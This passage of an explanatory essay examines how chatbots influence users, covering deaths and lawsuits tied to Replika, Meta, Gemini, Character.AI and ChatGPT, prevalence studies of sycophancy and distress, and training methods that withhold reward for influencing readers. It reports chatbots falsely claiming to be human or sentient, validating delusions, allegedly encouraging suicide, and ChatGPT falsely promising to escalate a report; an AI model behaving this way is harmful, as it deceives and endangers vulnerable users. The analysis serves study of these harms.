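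That judgement of Bing holds up well. But the essay also called Bing harmless partly because it "won't tell you things you can't easily find on the internet anyway". That reason covers only the danger from information a chatbot supplies, while several of the later cases centre on a relationship with the chatbot, which a web search can't provide.

### The engineer who tested LaMDA

Eight months before Bing's chatbot appeared, Google engineer Blake Lemoine had become convinced that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot model he was testing, was a person. He was checking whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language, but he also talked to it about religion, rights and death. It wrote that it was a person and that being switched off would be like dying.

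Lemoine came to believe it. He wrote to Google's executives, invited a lawyer to represent the model, and told his story to Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post, who published it in June 2022. Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. The company put him on leave, then dismissed him in July.

Each step is unusually well documented because Lemoine described his beliefs and actions and published a transcript. But the transcript combines several sessions, and in one question he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. A model trained to continue a conversation sensibly would probably agree, so its agreement is weak evidence that it had feelings or was trying to recruit him. He also told Tiku that he reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist.

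Lemoine, more than anyone else in these cases, resembles the operator in the old argument about oracles. He understood the technology and his job was to look for faults, yet the text still persuaded him to act on the system's behalf. But his colleagues were not persuaded, and he had no power to release anything. An organisation with several operators can withstand one of them being persuaded, but that protection is harder to provide for someone who talks to a chatbot alone.

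### Journeys that began in a conversation

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. Over the previous weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. Prosecutors read some of them to the court. Sarai replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin, and called it "very wise" when he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen.

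Neither the text nor the act is in doubt, but the connection between them is weak. Chail joined Replika in early December, but earlier that year he had already applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. He said he wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital. The judge found that Chail had homicidal thoughts and acted on them before he became psychotic.

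Sarai could not have given Chail the plan, though its approval may have strengthened his resolve. A friend who heard the same confession might have called the police. The judge was sentencing Chail, so he did not have to decide how much Sarai's replies had contributed to the crime.

The order of events is clearer in the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey whose mind had declined after a stroke. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in August 2025 that Wongbandue had exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to visit, and gave him an address in New York.

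In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and hurried out after dark to catch a train, although his wife tried to keep him at home. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

His family gave Reuters the messages, so the text is known. His belief is fairly easy to infer from the packed suitcase, and he would have had no reason to make the journey without the invitation. But the fall was an accident that could have happened on any walk to a station. Meta declined to comment on the death but said that the persona did not purport to be Kendall Jenner, with whom the company had developed an earlier version. The chat included a notice that an AI generated the messages, but he apparently believed the persona's assurances instead.

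Joel Gavalas described a third journey in a suit he filed against Google in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old who lived in Florida. He alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, presented itself as Jonathan's conscious and loving wife and drew him into an imaginary covert war. In September 2025, according to the complaint, Gemini sent Jonathan to a place near Miami airport to intercept a truck carrying a robot. He allegedly drove there with knives and tactical gear and waited, but no truck came. Jonathan died by suicide a few days later, and his father alleges that Gemini had encouraged him to see death as a way of joining it.

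Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. It added that its models generally handle such conversations well but are not perfect. Both accounts could be true, because a long conversation can contain both the referrals and the fantasy. If the father's version is right, strangers were safe that night only because the truck the chatbot described did not exist.

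### Two teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, also of Florida, was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented or famous characters, and become attached to a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), his mother told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had posed as a romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him that it wasn't human or that he should talk to someone who could help. On his last night he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it answered, "Please do, my sweet king."

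The reply is ambiguous. In a romance it welcomes a lover, and a model continuing the story could have written it without any reference to death. But a boy who had written about suicide could have read it as being about death. A safer design would have ended the romance at the first mention of suicide, so that no later line could be read that way.

Garcia cannot fully check what her son meant, either, because Character Technologies, the company behind the app, claims his other final messages as trade secrets. Her lawyers have read them, but she has not. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he had been struggling with his mental health. Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) reports that the company pointed to its safety measures, including a ban on users under 14 and a rule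 against glorifying self-harm. Since his death, the app has also shown a crisis line in response to certain phrases. Garcia told the senators that the company had marketed the app as safe for ages 12 and up.

Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose father challenged Altman's phrase about low stakes, used a general assistant, not a companion app. In the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, his parents allege that ChatGPT first helped him with homework and over several months became a "confidant and therapist". They also allege that it gave him information about suicide methods. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they wrote that it pulled him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place" when a trusted person might have urged him to get professional help.

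OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 answer to the suit, it argued that he had misused the product and bypassed its safeguards, that he had thought about suicide for years before, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. His parents argue that the company could have detected and stopped the conversations, as it already did when users asked for copyrighted material.

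On the day they sued, OpenAI conceded in a post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had made a similar admission about Bing two and a half years earlier, but by 2025 the consequences in dispute were far more serious than an unpleasant tone.

### What the courts have decided

As far as published reports show, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a user's death by the beginning of December 2026. The most important ruling, in May 2025, decided only whether Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, its founders and Google could continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling is not evidence that the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

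Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the whole suit, because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the company had compared its chatbot to video games without explaining how a model's strings of words express ideas in the same way. The Courthouse News headline and the comments of Garcia's lawyer both went further than the ruling, which left the question open.

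Conway also let Garcia treat the app as a defective product, but only for claims arising from its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not from ideas or expressions in it. The law professor Eric Goldman criticized both rulings in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025). He argued that words strung together are speech by definition and that the real question is who is speaking. He also thinks the distinction between design and expression fails because nobody can discuss the defects of such an app without discussing what it says.

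Goldman's second objection is serious for any harm that occurs through text. A missing age check is plainly a design choice. Sycophancy is harder to classify because developers produce it through training, like other product features, but it reaches the user only as sentences. If courts treat those sentences as protected expression, product liability would not cover much of what researchers have measured, but almost any reply could be grounds for a suit if courts treat the training as design.

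Google remained a defendant too. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model originated in LaMDA and that Google supplied the computing services the company needed. She also cited Google employees who had warned before the app existed that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Conway found that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. Google strongly disagreed with the decision and said it had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it.

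In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle before these claims went to trial, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to complete the agreement. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records that the companies settled other suits over young users at the same time, including one involving a second teenager's suicide. A settlement is not an admission, and the settlements left the speech question and the cause of Setzer's death undecided.

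Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company cited high development costs, and puts its debts at more than $50 million. The lawsuits were evidently only part of its trouble. The app continues to run while the company looks for a buyer. Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to the company's technology and other intellectual property.

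Most of the private suits against OpenAI are now grouped in one proceeding. According to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California judge ordered the coordination of 12 of them, including Raine's, in February 2026 and paused them until a trial judge could take over. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine opposed it. Lawyers have continued to file suits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on 1 December, treats it as unsettled whether the law can hold the company responsible.

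In their request for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers listed the features of ChatGPT that they consider defective: a lasting memory for intimate details, a show of human empathy, sycophancy, pressure to continue the conversation, and constant availability. The experiments support some of these claims better than others. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth increased attachment, but memory made almost no difference over a month. The lawyers also assert that chatbots can cause psychosis in "unsuspecting users", but the present evidence suggests only that they may amplify it in vulnerable ones.

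### Proving that a reply caused a death

The cases differ in which step is uncertain, and a complete transcript settles only the first.

| Reader | What the system wrote | What the reader believed or felt | Whether the text changed what he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roose | Published transcript | His own account | Yes: he wrote about it |
| Lemoine | Published transcript, edited | His own account | Yes, by his own account |
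| Chail | Messages read in court | Psychiatric evidence and his messages | Doubtful, since his plan came first |
| Wongbandue | Messages his family gave to Reuters | Inferred from his trip | Very probably, for the trip; the fall was an accident |
| Gavalas | Messages quoted in his father's complaint | Alleged | Alleged |
| Setzer | Partly public, partly secret | Inferred; his last messages are disputed evidence | Alleged, and never tried |
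| Raine | Messages that each side quotes selectively | Inferred | Alleged; OpenAI denies it |

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not contributed to the harm, and usually that the harm would not have happened without it. This is hard to show for a chatbot because nobody can observe how a teenager's year would have gone without it. He may have used it heavily because he was already ill. If he has died, he cannot testify about what a message meant to him, and in the worst cases the conversation contains both good and bad advice.

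For a drug, courts can turn to statistics. Let *R* be the risk of some harm among people who took it, divided by the risk among similar people who did not. If the drug never prevents the harm, then

share of cases among users that the drug caused = (*R* − 1) / *R*

Suppose that 20 people in a large group would have had a mental health crisis without a chatbot, and that 30 have one with it. *R* is then 1.5, and the share of crises caused by the chatbot is one third. If all 30 families sued, each would have a one-in-three chance of being right, and on this evidence alone all would lose, although the chatbot had caused ten of the crises. If 60 people had a crisis with the chatbot, *R* would be 3 and all 60 families would win, including the 20 whose relatives would have fallen ill anyway.

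Nobody has measured *R* for chatbots, and doing so would be difficult because people in trouble seek chatbots out and some conversations presumably prevent a crisis. Plaintiffs therefore depend on details of the individual case, and the quality of this evidence varies widely. Wongbandue went looking for an address he knew only because a chatbot had given it to him, which is about as specific as such evidence can be.

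Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died after using ChatGPT. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions. On the back of one of Mathias's paintings are the words, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." The repetition makes it plausible that the conversations shaped how he described his suffering, but it does not establish who introduced the words or that the idea led to his death.

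Researchers would normally try to settle such questions by repeating the conversation with one reply changed. A company could rerun an old model on a stored transcript to find out whether the harmful reply was typical or rare, which would help to show a defect. Outsiders cannot do this reliably when models change or disappear. Even the company could not find out this way what the user would have done after a better reply.

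The argument that a person stands between the text and the act also appears in law. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold someone responsible for another person's suicide or crime, because they regard a deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation. They make exceptions, particularly when the defendant could have foreseen the act, so much of the litigation is about what the companies knew. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

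In other cases, someone besides the user was the victim. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a separate suit by his estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued for dismissal because a similar case was already under way in state court, so the ruling did not address causation.

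Soelberg's mother was not the one reading the replies, so she could not ignore them or check them with a friend. People who argue that the reader's judgement makes chat safe usually assume that the reader is the one who bears the consequences.

### Suits that depend less on the cause of one death

Some plaintiffs have brought claims that do not require proof that a chatbot persuaded anyone. Families of victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits against OpenAI. As Michigan Public (2026) reported, OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". The families allege that the company was negligent not to tell the authorities and that ChatGPT was defective. The claim about reporting does not depend on whether ChatGPT's replies encouraged the shooter, because a warning might have prevented the attack either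 way. OpenAI has said that it banned the account in 2025 and judged at the time that the account did not meet the threshold for a report to the police.

In this kind of claim, the conversation is evidence of danger that the company held, much as a therapist's notes might be. Such claims also conflict with the privacy that makes people willing to confide in a chatbot. They would not have helped Wongbandue, whose messages contained no threat to anyone.

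Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of eight other states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of deceiving the public, and parents especially, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states say the products encouraged violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and fed delusions. They also describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of keeping users engaged and dependent.

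A state that sues over misleading claims generally has to show what the company told consumers and whether it was true. It can use the deaths as examples without proving that ChatGPT caused each one, though it would probably need that proof to recover damages for them. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages, and orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Beyond chat, the suits cover children's data and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and in some of them the states ask for limits on self-improving AI.

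OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and that it would work with the states on industry-wide rules. In August 2026 it had released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards on suicide and sexual content. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before that release. The states answer that it is far from clear that the new version is less dangerous. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

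## How small rates of harm add up, and why they go unnoticed

Court files describe a few conversations in detail, but they don't show how many similar ones never led to a lawsuit. The companies hold logs that could be used to find out, and two have published estimates. Anthropic looked for conversations in which its chatbot might have led users astray, while OpenAI counted users who seemed to be in trouble.

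### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a chatbot can weaken a person's control over her own life. If the chatbot told the tenant that her landlord was certainly plotting against her, it could distort her picture of reality. If she asked it whether he was a bad person and adopted the answer, its moral judgement would replace hers. And if she sent a furious letter it had written, even though she cares more about a quiet life than about the money, she would not be acting on her own values.

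The researchers worked from summaries instead of reading users' conversations. A small model first filtered out conversations that were irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and any in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion, and software grouped the results and summarised each group. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

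| Kind of distortion | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | User relies on the chatbot for moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | User hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

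The rates of severe potential include conversations that could lead someone astray, whether or not they did. For example, a user may read that a conspiracy against her is "CONFIRMED" and not believe it. The last column also includes moderate cases, so its rate for action is slightly higher than the previous column's. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

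Counting moderate and severe cases together, Sharma and colleagues found such potential in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate was about 5 per cent for society and culture, and about the same for health. It was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. A chart published by Anthropic shows somewhat higher rates for the first three topics, at 9.5, 6.2 and 5.6 per cent respectively.

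When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it usually did so by validating what they already believed, and rarely by inventing facts. When the risk concerned users' actions, they had mostly asked for complete scripts. Some had Claude write every message to a romantic interest over 50 to 100 exchanges, choose the emojis, and say how many hours to wait before sending. Anthropic stresses that users asked for these verdicts and scripts, and so gave up their own judgement voluntarily. That seems fair for many of them, but the potential for harm was also more common among users who appeared vulnerable, such as those in a crisis.

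About 720 conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 270 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some people in the first group ended relationships, filed documents or moved away, and most of the group continued to hold the false belief. People in the second group sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

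Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But errors could also inflate them. The researchers looked for such signs only in conversations already rated moderate or severe, about 13,000 of them for action. If the model had misclassified 1 in 50 of those, it would have produced about 260 false cases.

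### A rise over time, and good ratings

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps these for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

Nobody knows why the rate rose. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, whereas a fault in a new model should appear at once. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as models made fewer obvious mistakes, users may have reported fewer of them, so personal conversations made up more of the feedback. A shift towards riskier topics can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those topics.

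Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below average when a conversation showed that the user had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that was not their own, often because the user was already expressing regret. But ratings stayed above average when the user had adopted a false belief, since people cannot mark a conversation down for a false belief they still hold.

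Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select among the answers. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. Training with such a reward model would therefore probably not make this problem much worse, but it would not correct it.

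### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble. Earlier that month, Altman had said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
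| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, since one person can show more than one sign, and the message figure for suicide also covers less explicit signs. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rates, each headcount would be about an eighth higher, but OpenAI did not update the rates in that post. The DT Next opinion piece *Moral hazard* objected that the October figures came without earlier ones, so nobody could tell whether matters had improved.

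These rates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. Some people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic in a given week, and some of them talk to a chatbot for that reason. The estimates also describe only the user's state, so someone who mentions a plan for suicide and receives a crisis hotline number counts the same as someone whom ChatGPT encourages to carry it out.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. A count of users with signs of mania would include him, although drugs had triggered the episode.

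OpenAI also warns that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 of a million users show signs of psychosis and the system catches 320 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 2,500 of the others, that adds about 400 people. The reported rate would then be 720 in a million, or about 0.07 per cent, and more than half of those flagged would show no such signs.

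The newest figure comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a search of the medical records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a Tennessee medical centre since December 2022. For 28 of them, or 0.013 per cent, clinicians had described chatbot use that made psychosis worse. This figure measures something different from OpenAI's estimates, although Bergson and colleagues suggest that the two agree. It covers patients over more than three years whose clinicians happened to write down their chatbot use, while OpenAI's estimates cover everybody who used ChatGPT in one week.

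The chatbot seemed to have amplified symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and to have started them in three. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm, of which a much larger share, 44.9 per cent, described a suspected new mental illness. However, people who respond to a survey about harm are not a representative sample of users, and they may not know about earlier symptoms that a clinician would recognise. Neither source can provide the risk ratio that a court would want.

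### From a rate to a number of people

If one conversation in 1,000 has serious potential for harm, and a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day, then

100,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 100,000 such conversations a day

Sharma and colleagues do the same calculation with their rate for severe reality distortion and get 76,000 conversations out of 100 million, a total they consider conservative for a large chatbot. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* reports that people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, though a conversation contains many messages. We can only guess whether Claude's rate applies to another company's product.

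To get from potential harm to harm, one also has to know what readers do. Let *a* be the share who act on the reply, and *b* the share of the same people who would have done the same thing without it. Then

extra harmful acts = conversations × rate × (*a* − *b*)

| Act after the reply (*a*) | Would have acted anyway (*b*) | Extra acts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 75,000 |
| 75% | 65% | 10,000 |
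| 10% | 0% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 9% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 12% | −2,000 |

In the last row, the conversations prevent more harmful acts than they cause, perhaps because talking to the chatbot gives some people time to calm down.

There is some evidence about *a*. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial with 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* puts the figure at 60 per cent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. Most of that advice was presumably sensible, and people might be slower to follow bad advice. In the Claude data, about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion also showed signs that the user had adopted the belief.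 The 10 per cent in the table comes from this figure, which is a very rough guide because it counts beliefs as well as acts and misses whatever users did not report.

Nobody has measured *b*, and it matters as much as *a*. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband has usually been thinking about it for some time.

The sum also counts conversations, not people. If the risk were spread evenly, someone who had three conversations a day would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one dangerous conversation within a year:

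1 − 0.999^1,095 ≈ 0.67

The risk surely varies between users, since a programmer may never have such a conversation while someone in a delusional spiral may have one every night. The 100,000 conversations each day could involve many people once each or far fewer people repeatedly. These cases call for different responses, but Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so their data can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

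### One model instead of many advisers

Human advisers also give a lot of bad advice, but their separate mistakes can largely cancel out when added together, whereas a single model's bias cannot.

Suppose that a million people each inherit $10,000 and ask how much to keep in cash, and that the best answer for all of them is $3,000. Each asks a different human adviser, whose answer is typically wrong by $2,000 in one direction or the other. With independent errors of typical size *σ* and a shared bias *B*, the average of *n* answers is off by about

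*B*, give or take *σ*/√*n*

The human advisers have no shared bias in this example, so their average recommendation is off by about $2,000/√1,000,000, or $2. Now suppose everyone asks the same chatbot, which always recommends holding $500 too much in cash. Its error for each person is a quarter of a typical human adviser's, but it moves an extra $500 million into cash in total, compared with a net error of about $2 million for the human advisers.

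Real chatbots have such leanings. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, 83 per cent of AI replies giving financial advice mentioned liquidity (how easily savings can be turned into cash), though only 6 per cent of users had raised it. A shared leaning can also be good. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending recommended in standard economic models.

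People share biases too, so the contrast with human advisers is weaker than the example suggests. A study described in the University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) found that both people and chatbots are far more likely to suggest doing something extra than cutting something out. The comparison therefore depends on how large the shared error is in each case, which researchers have hardly measured.

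Using several companies' models helps only if their faults differ. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how a range of models would reply to excerpts from the chat logs of 18 users who had experienced delusions. All the model families showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient. The rate ranged from about 11 per cent for a small GPT-5.4 model to about 70 per cent for a version of Grok 4.20. Switching chatbots could therefore reduce a user's exposure to this behaviour considerably without eliminating it.

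Sycophancy is an unusual shared bias because it makes both sides of a dispute surer of their positions and can leave the average view unchanged. Millions of quarrels like the tenant's could become slightly harder to end without any shift in public opinion.

An update to a shared model can also change the advice all its users get within a day, as GPT-4o's sycophantic update did. A developer can correct a fault for everyone at once, which no one could do for a million human advisers, but only after finding it.

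### What keeps the harm out of sight

Chatbot conversations are private, for good reasons. Companies scan them automatically, but their staff can read only a few. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages among the millions it had to search. Doctors see little more than the companies do. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

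Even a user who tries to report harm can fail. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review by OpenAI, which it could not do. Brooks asked whether this was true, and it assured him that it was. With Brooks's permission, Adler analysed more than a million words of the conversation for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

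Many users don't want to complain. Khaleej Times reports that one of the first signs of trouble at OpenAI came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who were having wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. The users wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman found the emails strange and had colleagues look into them, but a system that only counted happy customers would have recorded these conversations as successes.

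Some effects appear only after a study has ended. In a five-day trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice. Their sense of closeness to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them, so a study of first conversations would have missed most of the change. Akbulut and colleagues add that effects outside the conversation, such as those on users' other relationships, remain largely unexamined. Five days is also too short to measure later outcomes, such as whether someone regrets a divorce.

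These harms also happen without chatbots, so no single case stands out, and finding an increase requires a comparison group. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users would end a relationship in a given month anyway, and that some habit of the chatbot raises this to 1,030. In a trial with a million people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 45, so the 30 extra cases could not be detected. With 100 million in each group, the difference would be 3,000 and the chance variation only about 450. Only the largest chatbot companies have that many users. They already run such trials, but they mostly measure ratings and return visits, and few would want to ask users whether their relationships had ended.

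Most safety tests also examine too little of a conversation. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, point out that these tests usually score a single reply or a few turns, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the model's context, failures to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. OpenAI reports that its updated GPT-5 remained more than 95 per cent reliable in the company's own set of difficult long conversations, so developers can improve reliability in long conversations if they test for it. The release tests for GPT-4o's April update had a simpler gap, since none measured sycophancy.

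Longer tests would still miss some harm, because a user can lose sleep and stop seeing friends while every reply looks harmless. Morrin and colleagues also warn that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind. They propose that volunteers donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. Such a study could show what happened to people after the conversation, and how often.

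### Which parts of the low-stakes premise the figures test

The claim that one reply does little harm is fairly well supported. About 98 per cent of the Claude conversations had at most mild potential for any of the three distortions. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and many of the severe conversations contained dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so the ratings cannot show how much any single reply contributed.

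The figures bear more directly on the claim that all replies together do little harm. When a product has hundreds of millions of users, a rate below 1 in 1,000 can still add up to a large total. The figures don't show that the total is large, though, because nobody knows *a* − *b* and neither company weighed the harm against the good that other conversations did.

The weakest claim is that somebody would notice. Anthropic found these patterns, so a company can find them if it builds a tool for the purpose. But it published its findings in January 2026, about seven months after the sharpest part of the rise, and users' feedback in the meantime was more favourable than average.

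## Rules and safeguards that limit influence through text

Developers can try to prevent harmful influence by changing what training rewards, testing a model before release or stepping in during a conversation. Lawmakers can require some of these steps. The evidence that these measures work is uneven, and several popular safeguards target things that seem to have little effect on how a chatbot influences its readers.

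### Training that gives no credit for changing the user

A user's rating of a reply reflects both the reply's quality and any effect it had on her judgement. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to stop rewarding a system for influencing people. The researchers call part of an AI's surroundings, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what they want for it and a system could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. They try to leave the system with nothing to gain from changing people's beliefs, rather than listing the beliefs people should have.

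For chat, a diagram of the idea has three nodes: the reply, the reader's state of mind and the rating. One arrow runs directly from the reply to the rating, because a better reply deserves a higher rating. Another path runs through the reader's state of mind, because a flattered reader rates generously. A system can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The designers therefore calculate the reward as though the arrow from the reply to the reader's state of mind were missing.

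Let *y* be the reply, *y*₀ a harmless default reply, and *z*(*y*) the state of mind in which a reply leaves the reader. Then

ordinary reward = *R*(*y*, *z*(*y*))

path-specific reward = *R*(*y*, *z*(*y*₀))

If the default is the tenant's plain draft, which she rates 6, the draft that cites her lease still earns 8 because the letter itself is better. The draft that begins by flattering her earns 6 instead of 8. This method can reward an answer that people read while excluding the effect that reading it had on them, whereas Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle earns nothing for such an answer.

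Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though he were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing him and goes the long way. It still takes the short path if he ends up in the river by accident.

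They also tested the method on simulated recommender systems that earned a reward for each click, with users who grew more interested in the topics they saw. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time.

The method is hard to apply to chat, mainly because most of what makes a reply useful also works by changing what the reader thinks. Suppose another draft explains tenancy law so well that the tenant correctly sees that her letter is stronger than she had thought and raises her mark from 6 to 8. The path-specific reward is 6, the same as for flattery. In the simulation, the designers could separate users' tastes from their loyalty to the service, but informing someone can't be separated as cleanly from influencing her. A smoker who asks for help with quitting also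 wants the chatbot to change her, so an objective that leaves out such changes leaves out her own choice.

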